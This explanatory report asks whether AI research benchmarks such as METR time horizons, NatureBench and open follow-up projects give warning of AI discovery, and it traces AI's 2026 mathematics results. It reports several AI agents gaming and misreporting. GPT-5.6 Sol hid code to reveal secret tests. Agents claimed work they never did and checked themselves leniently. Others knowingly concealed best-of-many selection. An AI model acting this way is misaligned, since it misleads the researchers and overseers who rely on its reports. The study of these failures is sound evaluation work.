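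AI solved some famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, while the best agent on PaperBenchX was still failing on 86% of papers. This is evidence against the broad claim that AI must be good at replicating papers before it can produce important new results. However, people had posed those problems, so solving them wasn't open-ended discovery, and PaperBenchX contains no mathematics. The proofs are also weak evidence about whether replication has to come first in chemistry or photonics.

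If an agent made an open-ended discovery in photonics next month, with its full replication rate still at 14%, a precursor test that required 50% would have given no warning. This could happen quite easily, because a replication test sets the problem and usually allows one attempt, whereas an agent seeking a discovery can choose a problem that suits its tools and try many times. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts.

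But making many attempts helps only if the successful one can be identified. In a field without a quick way to verify results, the agent has to judge its own, which is roughly what current agents do worst on PaperBenchX and RECLAIM. Replication is therefore a more plausible precursor to discovery in such fields than in mathematics, and it would be more surprising if an agent with poor validation scores made a discovery in one of them.

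Such a discovery would refute the claim that replication at that level is a prerequisite, but not Wu, Tu and colleagues' argument about trust. If anything, people would have more reason to check the result independently, because the agent would have a record of producing plausible work that didn't hold up.

It would also be unfair to defend the test by switching afterwards to a threshold of a 50% mean score, which several models had already reached, because nobody set that threshold in advance. For now, a low replication score is poor evidence that open-ended discovery is far away, and a developer who waited for the score to rise before preparing safeguards might get no warning.

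## Long research tasks, with and without a score to improve

A replication task usually takes an agent hours, and the paper gives the result the agent should reach. Original research tends to take people weeks or months, and nobody knows the result beforehand. Length and the lack of a known result need separate tests, because an agent that can work for a long time may still be unable to tell whether its work is any good. The best-known metric for long tasks, the time horizon, mostly measures length.

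### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which the agent has a 50% success rate. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program can score nearly all of them.

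METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. A fourth person's failed attempt wouldn't change that result. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses an estimate.

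The agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from task length. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen. One way to write it is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\beta\,(\log_2 t - \log_2 h)\right)}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the agent's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls each time the task doubles in length. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is 50%. This is the formula from item response theory again, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty.

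Suppose an agent has these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

A curve with $h$ = 4 hours and $\beta$ = 0.7 fits these numbers, so the agent's time horizon is four hours, although none of the tasks takes four hours. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which is about one hour for this agent.

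The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work on its own. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every task at its time horizon. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

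The most important caveat for research is that METR's tasks require little context. METR calls a task two hours long if a new hire or freelancer could do it in two hours, with a full description and no history to catch up on. Researchers spend years learning which results in their field to trust, and a self-contained task can't test that. METR also found that agents did worst on messy tasks, and that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests were used.

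### The trend up to November 2026

According to the 2025 paper, time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. METR later enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing these figures, so they may have shifted. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

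The growth rate is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including the attempts that failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all off by the typical difference between two people, each time horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, which is a little over one doubling, or four to five months of progress at the recent rate.

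However, equal growth in time horizons doesn't always mean equal growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with a fairly small improvement, but needed a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty was close to what METR assumes, so the more recent part of the trend is probably less distorted.

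The larger problem with recent figures is a shortage of long tasks. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks should take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those. With the slope from the example above, an agent that completes 60% of 16-hour tasks has a time horizon of 24 hours, and one that completes 70% has a horizon of 37 hours. Two or three more successes on long tasks could make that difference. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval for the time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

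Scoring rules can also greatly change a model's measured time horizon, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to more than a year of progress at the recent rate. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

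In November 2026, METR addressed the shortage of long tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that should take people much longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One open-ended task was to design a new test of AI, which METR's staff do routinely. They did not judge any of the AI designs useful, even though the best models' time horizon reached a working week that same month. Another task was to score philosophical arguments, and models did this worse than people.

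Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees a similar gap between benchmarks and work inside AI companies. Naam estimated leading models' 80% time horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's general index. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI had observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google had observed. The exact ratios depend on how scores are converted to time horizons, and the companies define tasks differently from METR, but a gap that large is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

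### Research tasks with a score

The idea that agents do less well on long tasks goes back to an earlier METR study, *RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024), which compared agents with 61 experts on seven machine-learning problems, each with a score to improve. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. *PaperBench* showed the same pattern in 2025.

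That pattern no longer holds on at least some scored tasks. On Jaffe and Sherburn's 40-hour experiment-design tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computing time than the best experts. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check, mainly because it did well in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

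Beating a published scientific result is harder than beating an expert who has a day or two. *AIRS-Bench*, by Chaurasia, Charnalia and colleagues (2026), has 20 tasks from recent machine-learning papers, and agents beat the best human result on 4 of them. *NatureBench* (2026) extends the idea to the natural sciences. Its developers began with about 5,500 papers from ten journals in the *Nature* family and ended up with 90 tasks, in areas such as protein biology, molecular design and physical modelling. The agent receives the data and a description of each problem, but nothing that reveals the paper or its method, and it can't search the web. A program then compares the agent's predictions with hidden answers.

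Claude Opus 4.7, the best of twelve models, matched the published result on 47.8% of the 90 tasks and beat it by a relative margin of more than 0.1 on 16 of them (17.8%). In 45.5% of the successes, agents had turned the scientific problem into the familiar one of predicting labels from examples. Almost half of the failures came from choosing the wrong method, and another quarter came from running out of computing power. Misunderstanding the task was not a major cause.

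*AutoRSE* (2026) also suggests that agents prefer familiar methods when they have a score to improve. It gave agents 12 hours to improve systems that recommend products or content, and sorted the resulting 4,425 experiments by type. Only 8.3% changed the algorithm substantially, for instance by redesigning the model or its objective. Most of the others adjusted settings or combined existing models. This may be a sensible use of 12 hours, and the human experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks didn't invent new methods either.

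Agents do best when the question has one right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) used 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. Several of its answers first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. The calculations were unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But each question was precise enough to settle with a short final answer, and a physicist doing research has to find such a question first.

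### Follow-up papers on open questions

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used research questions whose answers were not already known. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before it fails. Another was to reduce the number of random samples a training method needs without making it less accurate. About half of the projects had no single number to improve, so the agent had to decide what experiment would answer the question. All 15 are posed open problems, since people supplied the questions, but nobody can check the solutions as quickly as a proof in Lean.

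The scientists also listed what a successful follow-up must contain. An AI system turned their answers into detailed conditions, which the scientists corrected. The agents could read these conditions and the original paper, its code and its data. They had internet access, no time limit and, for six of the projects, a machine with eight H200 chips. When an agent stopped, the team relaunched it up to five times to check and improve its work. Nine agents each wrote a paper for every one of the 15 projects and handed in their code and logs.

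GPT-6 Astra then graded every submission four times. A submission had to pass three gates: integrity (the paper truthfully describes the work), completeness (all the required files are there), and sufficiency (the result meets the scientist's conditions for success). None of the 135 submissions passed all three, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, passed both integrity and completeness. The table gives the number of submissions that passed, out of 15 for each agent. In the last three columns, a submission needs to meet only 90% of the conditions for that gate.

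| Agent | Integrity, all conditions | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most common integrity problems were that the paper didn't match the code (90 submissions), that its numbers contradicted the records (85) and that it claimed work the agent had never done (68). Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to see how this happened. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of model at two settings each but scheduled only one setting. It then wrote a program to check that nothing was missing, but gave it the faulty schedule instead of the original plan.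 The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent relied on it from then on.

In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method beat the older one on part of the data but did worse on the full set. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it had also missed its main target, then wrote the paper around those results. The agent had no deadline and could have tried a different approach, although a human researcher might also write up a failed project this way, and an honest negative result can be worth publishing.

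Most of the false numbers seem to have been taken from the wrong place in the agent's own files rather than invented. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did appear in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, measurement or run. For instance, an agent might report the accuracy of one version of its model as the accuracy of another. Outright cheating, such as writing a result directly into the code, was very rare.

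An automatic check of such papers that only looks for a reported number somewhere in the agent's files would accept between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that also tests whether the surrounding text points to the right experiment. People agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the others were also fine, so a reader still has to check those some other way.

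*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tested agents with less human input. Three agents received only a computer science topic and had to come up with an idea, test it and write a paper. This is closer to open-ended discovery, but failure is harder to interpret, because a weak paper could be due to a poor idea or poor experiments. The agents wrote 117 papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the text rated those by Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Zhang and colleagues then had agents review the papers alongside the underlying files, and people made a final assessment. None of the papers met the standard of a top conference.

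*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a smaller test with stricter human judging. Agents worked on the research questions from two unpublished papers, whose authors assessed the results. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents did the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

### Why agents do better when there is a score

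Put next to each other, the two groups of results look like this:

| Test | What counts as success | Best available result |
|---|---|---|
| *TheoPhysEval* | The right final answer | 49 of 50 |
| Chaurasia and colleagues | A better score than the best human result | 4 of 20 |
| *NatureBench* | A clearly better score than the published one | 16 of 90 |
| Lee and colleagues | Every condition set for the follow-up paper | 0 of 135, all agents together |
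| Zhang and colleagues | The standard of a top conference | 0 of 117, all agents together |

The tests in the table differ in their models, pass marks and graders as well as in whether they have a score, so the table alone doesn't show that agents can do research with a score and can't without one. Success rates on tasks with a score range from 18% to 98%, so having a score doesn't make a task easy. GPT-6 Astra attempted both the physics calculations and the follow-up papers, so a difference between models isn't the main reason for the contrast between those two results.

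#### Strict conditions

Some of the zeros arise because a submission must meet every condition. GPT-6 Astra met 83.6% of the project-specific conditions. If a project had ten such conditions, and the agent met each with that probability independently, it would meet all ten 17% of the time. With thirty conditions, it would meet them all less than 1% of the time. Some conditions also concern record-keeping, such as a dated plan written before the final tests, and 128 of the 135 submissions did not meet the requirements for files or records. Many good human papers would probably fail these conditions too. Lee and colleagues did not have scientists attempt the projects, so there is no human pass rate for comparison.

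The strict rule explains why the result was exactly zero, but requiring only 90% of the conditions at each gate would still leave a success rate of 6% or less. Going by the table of agents, at most 8 of the 135 submissions could have met that lower bar at all three gates. GPT-6 Astra could have had at most four of these, Claude Opus 5.5 three and GPT-5.6 Sol one. The actual total may be lower, because an agent's passes at different gates may have come on different projects. Many submissions also failed on the science itself. The analysis was inadequate in 104, and 83 missed the scientific targets.

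#### Model graders

A single AI model, itself one of the contestants, graded all of the follow-up papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with a model from a different company, and twice as many passed on integrity. Both graders ranked the companies' agents in the same order. If the more lenient grades are right, the count of 114 failures is too high, perhaps by a couple of dozen, but most submissions would still fail.

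People reached similar conclusions where they did the judging. They rejected both papers in the two case studies and made the final assessment of all 117 papers in Zhang and colleagues' study. The most misleading grader in that study was too generous because it couldn't see the files. Biased graders are therefore unlikely to explain the overall gap.

#### Time and computing power

Time limits don't explain it either, because Lee and colleagues didn't set any. The agents decided when to stop, and runs took about 14 hours on average. Among runs by the same agent, there was no meaningful link between running time and quality. Across different agents on the same project, longer runs went with worse papers, mainly because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. If anything, a lack of resources seems to matter more on scored tasks, since it accounted for a quarter of the failures on NatureBench.

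These comparisons can't show what would happen if someone made an agent continue. The relaunches were meant to keep the agent working, but they ended as soon as it judged its own paper complete, and agents are bad at judging that.

#### The missing verifier

The lack of an outside check is the most convincing explanation, but an outside check is more than a number to improve. About half of the follow-up projects included such a number, and no agent succeeded on those either. In the scored benchmarks, someone else's program runs the comparison, while in the follow-up projects the agent had to set up the comparison, run it, decide whether it was fair and report it. For example, Claude Fable 5's faulty schedule left some required runs missing. An external program with its own list of required runs would have found the gap at once.

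An outside score also keeps most reporting errors from affecting the result. NatureBench grades predictions against hidden answers, so an agent's score doesn't change if it describes its method wrongly. In TheoPhysEval, a right answer counts as right even if the write-up is poor. Nobody has tested how many of those agents would have passed an integrity check on a paper about the same work. The gap may therefore partly reflect weaknesses that agents also have on scored tasks, where the score doesn't reveal them.

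A verifier doesn't help if the agent sees the failure and gives up, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Researchers could test how much the missing verifier matters by letting agents see the grader's verdicts and revise their papers. If most papers then passed, the missing verifier would explain most of the gap, and a company could close it by building better checkers. If they still failed, the weakness would be in the research itself.

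#### Dishonest reporting

Some agents appear to mislead knowingly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe Owen's *InnovationEval* (2026), in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result on each dataset. The best of many runs will look good by luck even if the method is no better. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their logs show they were aware of it. Without the selection, little of the improvement remained. In this case, having a score to improve encouraged the misleading reporting.

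But the best agents' research isn't good enough even when they report it honestly. GPT-6 Astra passed the strict integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, and none of the 11 met all of the scientist's conditions.

Integrity has also improved quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 6 papers and its successor on 11, while Claude Opus 5 passed on none and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. Sufficiency stayed at zero throughout, so honest reporting appears to come before good open research and could serve as a precursor. With the 90% pass mark, however, Claude Fable 5 met the scientists' conditions on two papers without passing the integrity check on any. Either it did good science and described it badly, or the grader gave it credit for results that the model's records didn't support. If it did good science, an agent could make a discovery before it learned to report its work accurately, and someone waiting for integrity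 scores to rise would get no warning.

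## The order of events in mathematics

A long research project gives an agent many chances to misjudge its own work. Mathematics gives it fewer, because a person or a computer can check a finished proof without trusting whoever wrote it. AI has also produced a run of major results in mathematics, so we can start from those and look back at the abilities that came before them. These are the main events, mostly dated by when they were announced:

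| Date | What AI did | Did people already have the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Struggled with simple school word problems | Yes |
| November 2024 | Solved under 2% of FrontierMath, a research-level test | Yes |
| July 2025 | Reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes |
| October 2025 | Found published solutions to ten problems that looked unsolved | Yes |
| Early 2026 | Solved some minor problems left by Paul Erdős | No |
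| February 2026 | Solved over half of ten new research-level questions | Yes |
| May 2026 | Disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture | No |
| July 2026 | Disproved the Jacobian conjecture and proved the cycle double cover conjecture | No |
| August 2026 | Produced ten results on long-standing problems and a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis | No |
| September 2026 | Wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes |
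| September 2026 | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem | No |
| October 2026 | Solved or partly solved hundreds of open problems | No |
| November 2026 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled the exponent of matrix multiplication | No |
| December 2026 | Disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | No |

### Tests and small open problems

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer recall in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that five years earlier, every AI system had trouble with simple school word problems. Epoch AI built FrontierMath to test AI on much harder mathematics. It has several hundred original problems, each with a definite answer that a program can check, and many would take a specialist hours or days. When it launched in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of them.

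In May 2025, mathematicians at a meeting tried to write problems that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. One of them, Ken Ono, chose a problem he thought experts would recognise as an open question suitable for a doctoral student. The model solved it in about ten minutes, after first practising on a simpler version, according to Math Scholar's *New AI stuns mathematicians with its problem-solving skill*. Two months later, an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Scientific American reported that this was the minimum score for a gold medal and that only 26 of the 630 competitors did better. A model had therefore answered at least one research question before OpenAI's models reached gold-medal level in a school contest. The two tasks differ, however, because the Olympiad requires complete proofs, not just final answers.

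In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, it had found solutions that were already published. Searching the literature is a useful component skill, and in this case it came before solving the problems.

New solutions soon followed. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, got ChatGPT to prove a conjecture by a method no one had thought of. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to answer ten research-level questions with their models. Mathematicians had chosen the questions because they were unlikely to be in the training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the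 models solved over half, with varying amounts of human help.

### The unit distance conjecture and the summer of 2026

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and how fast that maximum grows as the number of points increases. Four points give four such pairs if they are the corners of a square with sides one unit long, and five if they form two equilateral triangles of that side length that share a side. Most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best for large numbers of points. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements that do substantially better.

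The model built a grid in a higher-dimensional space, where symmetries put many more pairs of points at the same distance, and then mapped it back to the plane. OpenAI asked several mathematicians to check the proof, and one of them, Will Sawin, soon improved on the model's arrangement, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. People had posed the question and chosen to test the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but they don't seem to have supplied the idea for the proof. Daniel Litt, another of the mathematicians, called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

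Two months later, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture after a friend asked Levent Alpöge about it, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. The conjecture was that if a function uses only polynomials to turn several numbers into several others, and a certain determinant calculated from its derivatives is a constant other than zero, then another polynomial function can undo it. Other people had confirmed the counterexample by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. A counterexample like this is easy to check, because it only takes calculating the determinant and confirming that two inputs give the same output.

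Columbia University mathematician Andrew Blumberg argued that finding one counterexample was a much smaller achievement than a proof would have been, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. But the same month, a public OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is that in any network that stays connected when you cut any single link, some set of loops uses every link exactly twice. The model finished in one hour, although its prompt called for at least eight, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

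On August 1, OpenAI published ten more results, in fields from coding theory to lattice cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an early version of GPT-6 Astra found the solutions using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. People then used the model to prepare the papers, and it translated each argument into Lean. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't report how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

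### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians long wondered whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow exists. The flow starts with fluid at rest and a smooth external force, and a vortex forms that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite.

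OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They assigned some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, told them about the easier result, and later passed useful ideas between groups.

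The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

People had also done much of the mathematics beforehand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how to create infinite speed by combining an endless series of well-behaved flows. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force wasn't smooth. The Millennium problem requires a smooth one. The agents appear to have solved that remaining difficulty, a hard step in a strategy that people had invented but hadn't managed to complete without AI.

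### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI released a much larger set of results from the same internal model. It published 722 papers on 372 problems, many of which have more than one paper. Williams reports 706 "significant results", which matches neither count, and doesn't explain how that figure was calculated. The number of problems, 372, is the most useful for comparison with other achievements.

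People chose these problems too. They gave the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted.

But people did much less to guide the model than they had with Navier–Stokes. Most results came from one prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which Leech and colleagues estimate to be between 1 million and 20 million tokens. The agents used about 130 billion tokens to solve Navier–Stokes, at least 6,500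 times as many. This suggests that AI can solve many open problems without a large team of agents. It doesn't mean that research came to need thousands of times less computing in a month, because most of the October problems were presumably easier than Navier–Stokes.

The release also made it harder to argue that AI was only good at finding counterexamples, because just 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples.

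### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function takes complex numbers as inputs, and the inputs at which it equals zero are called its zeros. Some of these are well understood, and the rest are called "non-trivial". Mathematicians already knew that the non-trivial zeros lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle of that strip, where the real part is 1/2, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

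AI produced two partial results before the full proof. In August, an Anthropic employee asked a research version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis itself. Claude failed, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). TechSpot reports that people contributed little beyond encouragement, such as telling it to "keep going".

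In October, OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none have a real part below 1/8, so the proof ruled out a quarter of the strip. It also limits the error in estimating the number of primes below $x$ to roughly $x^{7/8}$. For $x = 10^{16}$, that is about 100 trillion, a loose limit given that there are only about 280 trillion primes to count. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce the limit to roughly $x^{1/2}$, or about 100 million.

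Alpöge did far more to guide the proof in November than people had done for either partial result. He had planned to work on this problem since he was a student. He writes in his announcement that he combined two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting and then found the corresponding situation in the real problem. The proof builds on an argument by Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That argument relies on counting zeros more than once, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Claude suggested using an extremely long chain of operations called theta lifts to get a similar effect, and it did much of the technical work in areas that Alpöge had not mastered. His timeline starts on October 6, and he had the proof by about November 15.

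Alpöge also learned from other AI results. He writes that he recognised one of OpenAI's earlier arguments as a weaker form of Stepanov's method. AI may not have been necessary, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without it. Mathematicians are still working through that draft, according to Williams.

Two more results followed within two weeks. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest way to multiply two very large $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, according to GeekRadar (2026) in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges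 on one sphere*.

### What a proof checker makes unnecessary

A proof in a mathematics paper leaves out steps that experts can fill in, but a proof in Lean has to include every step. For example, to prove that the square of an even number is even, you can write the number as $2k$. Its square is then $4k^2 = 2(2k^2)$, which is twice a whole number. In Lean, each of those steps has to follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails. The checking is mechanical and doesn't require an understanding of why the proof works, so the kernel can check 17 million lines the same way it checks three.

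There are still some ways to go wrong. A proof could be valid but prove a slightly different theorem, or its writer could add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. The Lean and Mathlib communities explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) how they ruled out such problems within a day:

1. They used a statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted.
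2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

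A proof checker replaces several skills that research usually requires. A system with a checker doesn't need to judge whether its own result is right, which was the main weakness of agents on replication and on long research projects. It can also be unreliable, because it can discard any number of failed proofs and keep the one that passes. And it doesn't need to report its work accurately, since a misleading summary doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

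With a proof checker, a proof doesn't even have to be clearly written. When Alpöge had Claude write up the argument in ordinary mathematical prose, it came to more than 250,000 pages, and he released only the Lean version. Rubinstein used AI models to help write a guide to the proof, but the 265-page draft still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. Without a checker, people could have needed years to find out whether the proof was right.

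People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had the statement. It took more work for the October release, in which 42% of the problems came with a complete Lean proof, because people had to compare more than 150 sets of statements with the original problems. A checker also doesn't test whether a theorem is new or interesting. It would have accepted all the published solutions that GPT-5 found in October 2025.

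However, proof checkers don't fully explain AI's success in mathematics. People checked the unit distance proof, and the Navier–Stokes agents had their proof before GPT-6 Astra translated it into Lean. In both cases the model must have been able to produce a sound argument without a proof checker confirming the final result. The October release of 722 papers also suggests this, since four days later OpenAI had withdrawn only 3 proofs and repaired 14, even though most of the problems had no complete Lean proof. More mistakes may have turned up later, but this record is much better than agents' record on experimental papers. AI models seem better at judging mathematical arguments than their own experiments, perhaps because a proof contains all the evidence needed to assess it.

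### Which abilities came first

The order of events in mathematics gives little evidence that a separate skill, such as proposing hypotheses, has to come before discovery. AI did well on problems with known answers, then solved minor open problems, then famous ones. This seems to fit the expected order well, but these problems mostly require the same skill at increasing levels of difficulty, so the easier ones would be solved first anyway.

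Writing formal proofs is a better candidate, because it is a distinct skill and we can date its progress. On September 4, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026). Anthropic explains that it was the first complete formal proof of the theorem and that Claude worked on it largely on its own for 11 days. Claude didn't need to discover the argument, because Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s. Eleven weeks later, Alpöge and Claude released a formal proof that was probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written. A proof that long would have been close to useless without the ability to formalise it, so formalisation was nearly a prerequisite for establishing this result, though not for the unit distance result, whose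 proof people could read.

AI passed through some other stages so fast that a test would hardly have caught them. When AI proofs were at most three or four pages long, a Google researcher told Nature that ten pages might be possible soon but a hundred were beyond current models. OpenAI's October paper on the zeta function was 199 pages long. Someone who was waiting for AI to write good 50-page proofs before expecting a major result would also not have expected the Jacobian counterexample, which didn't need a long proof.

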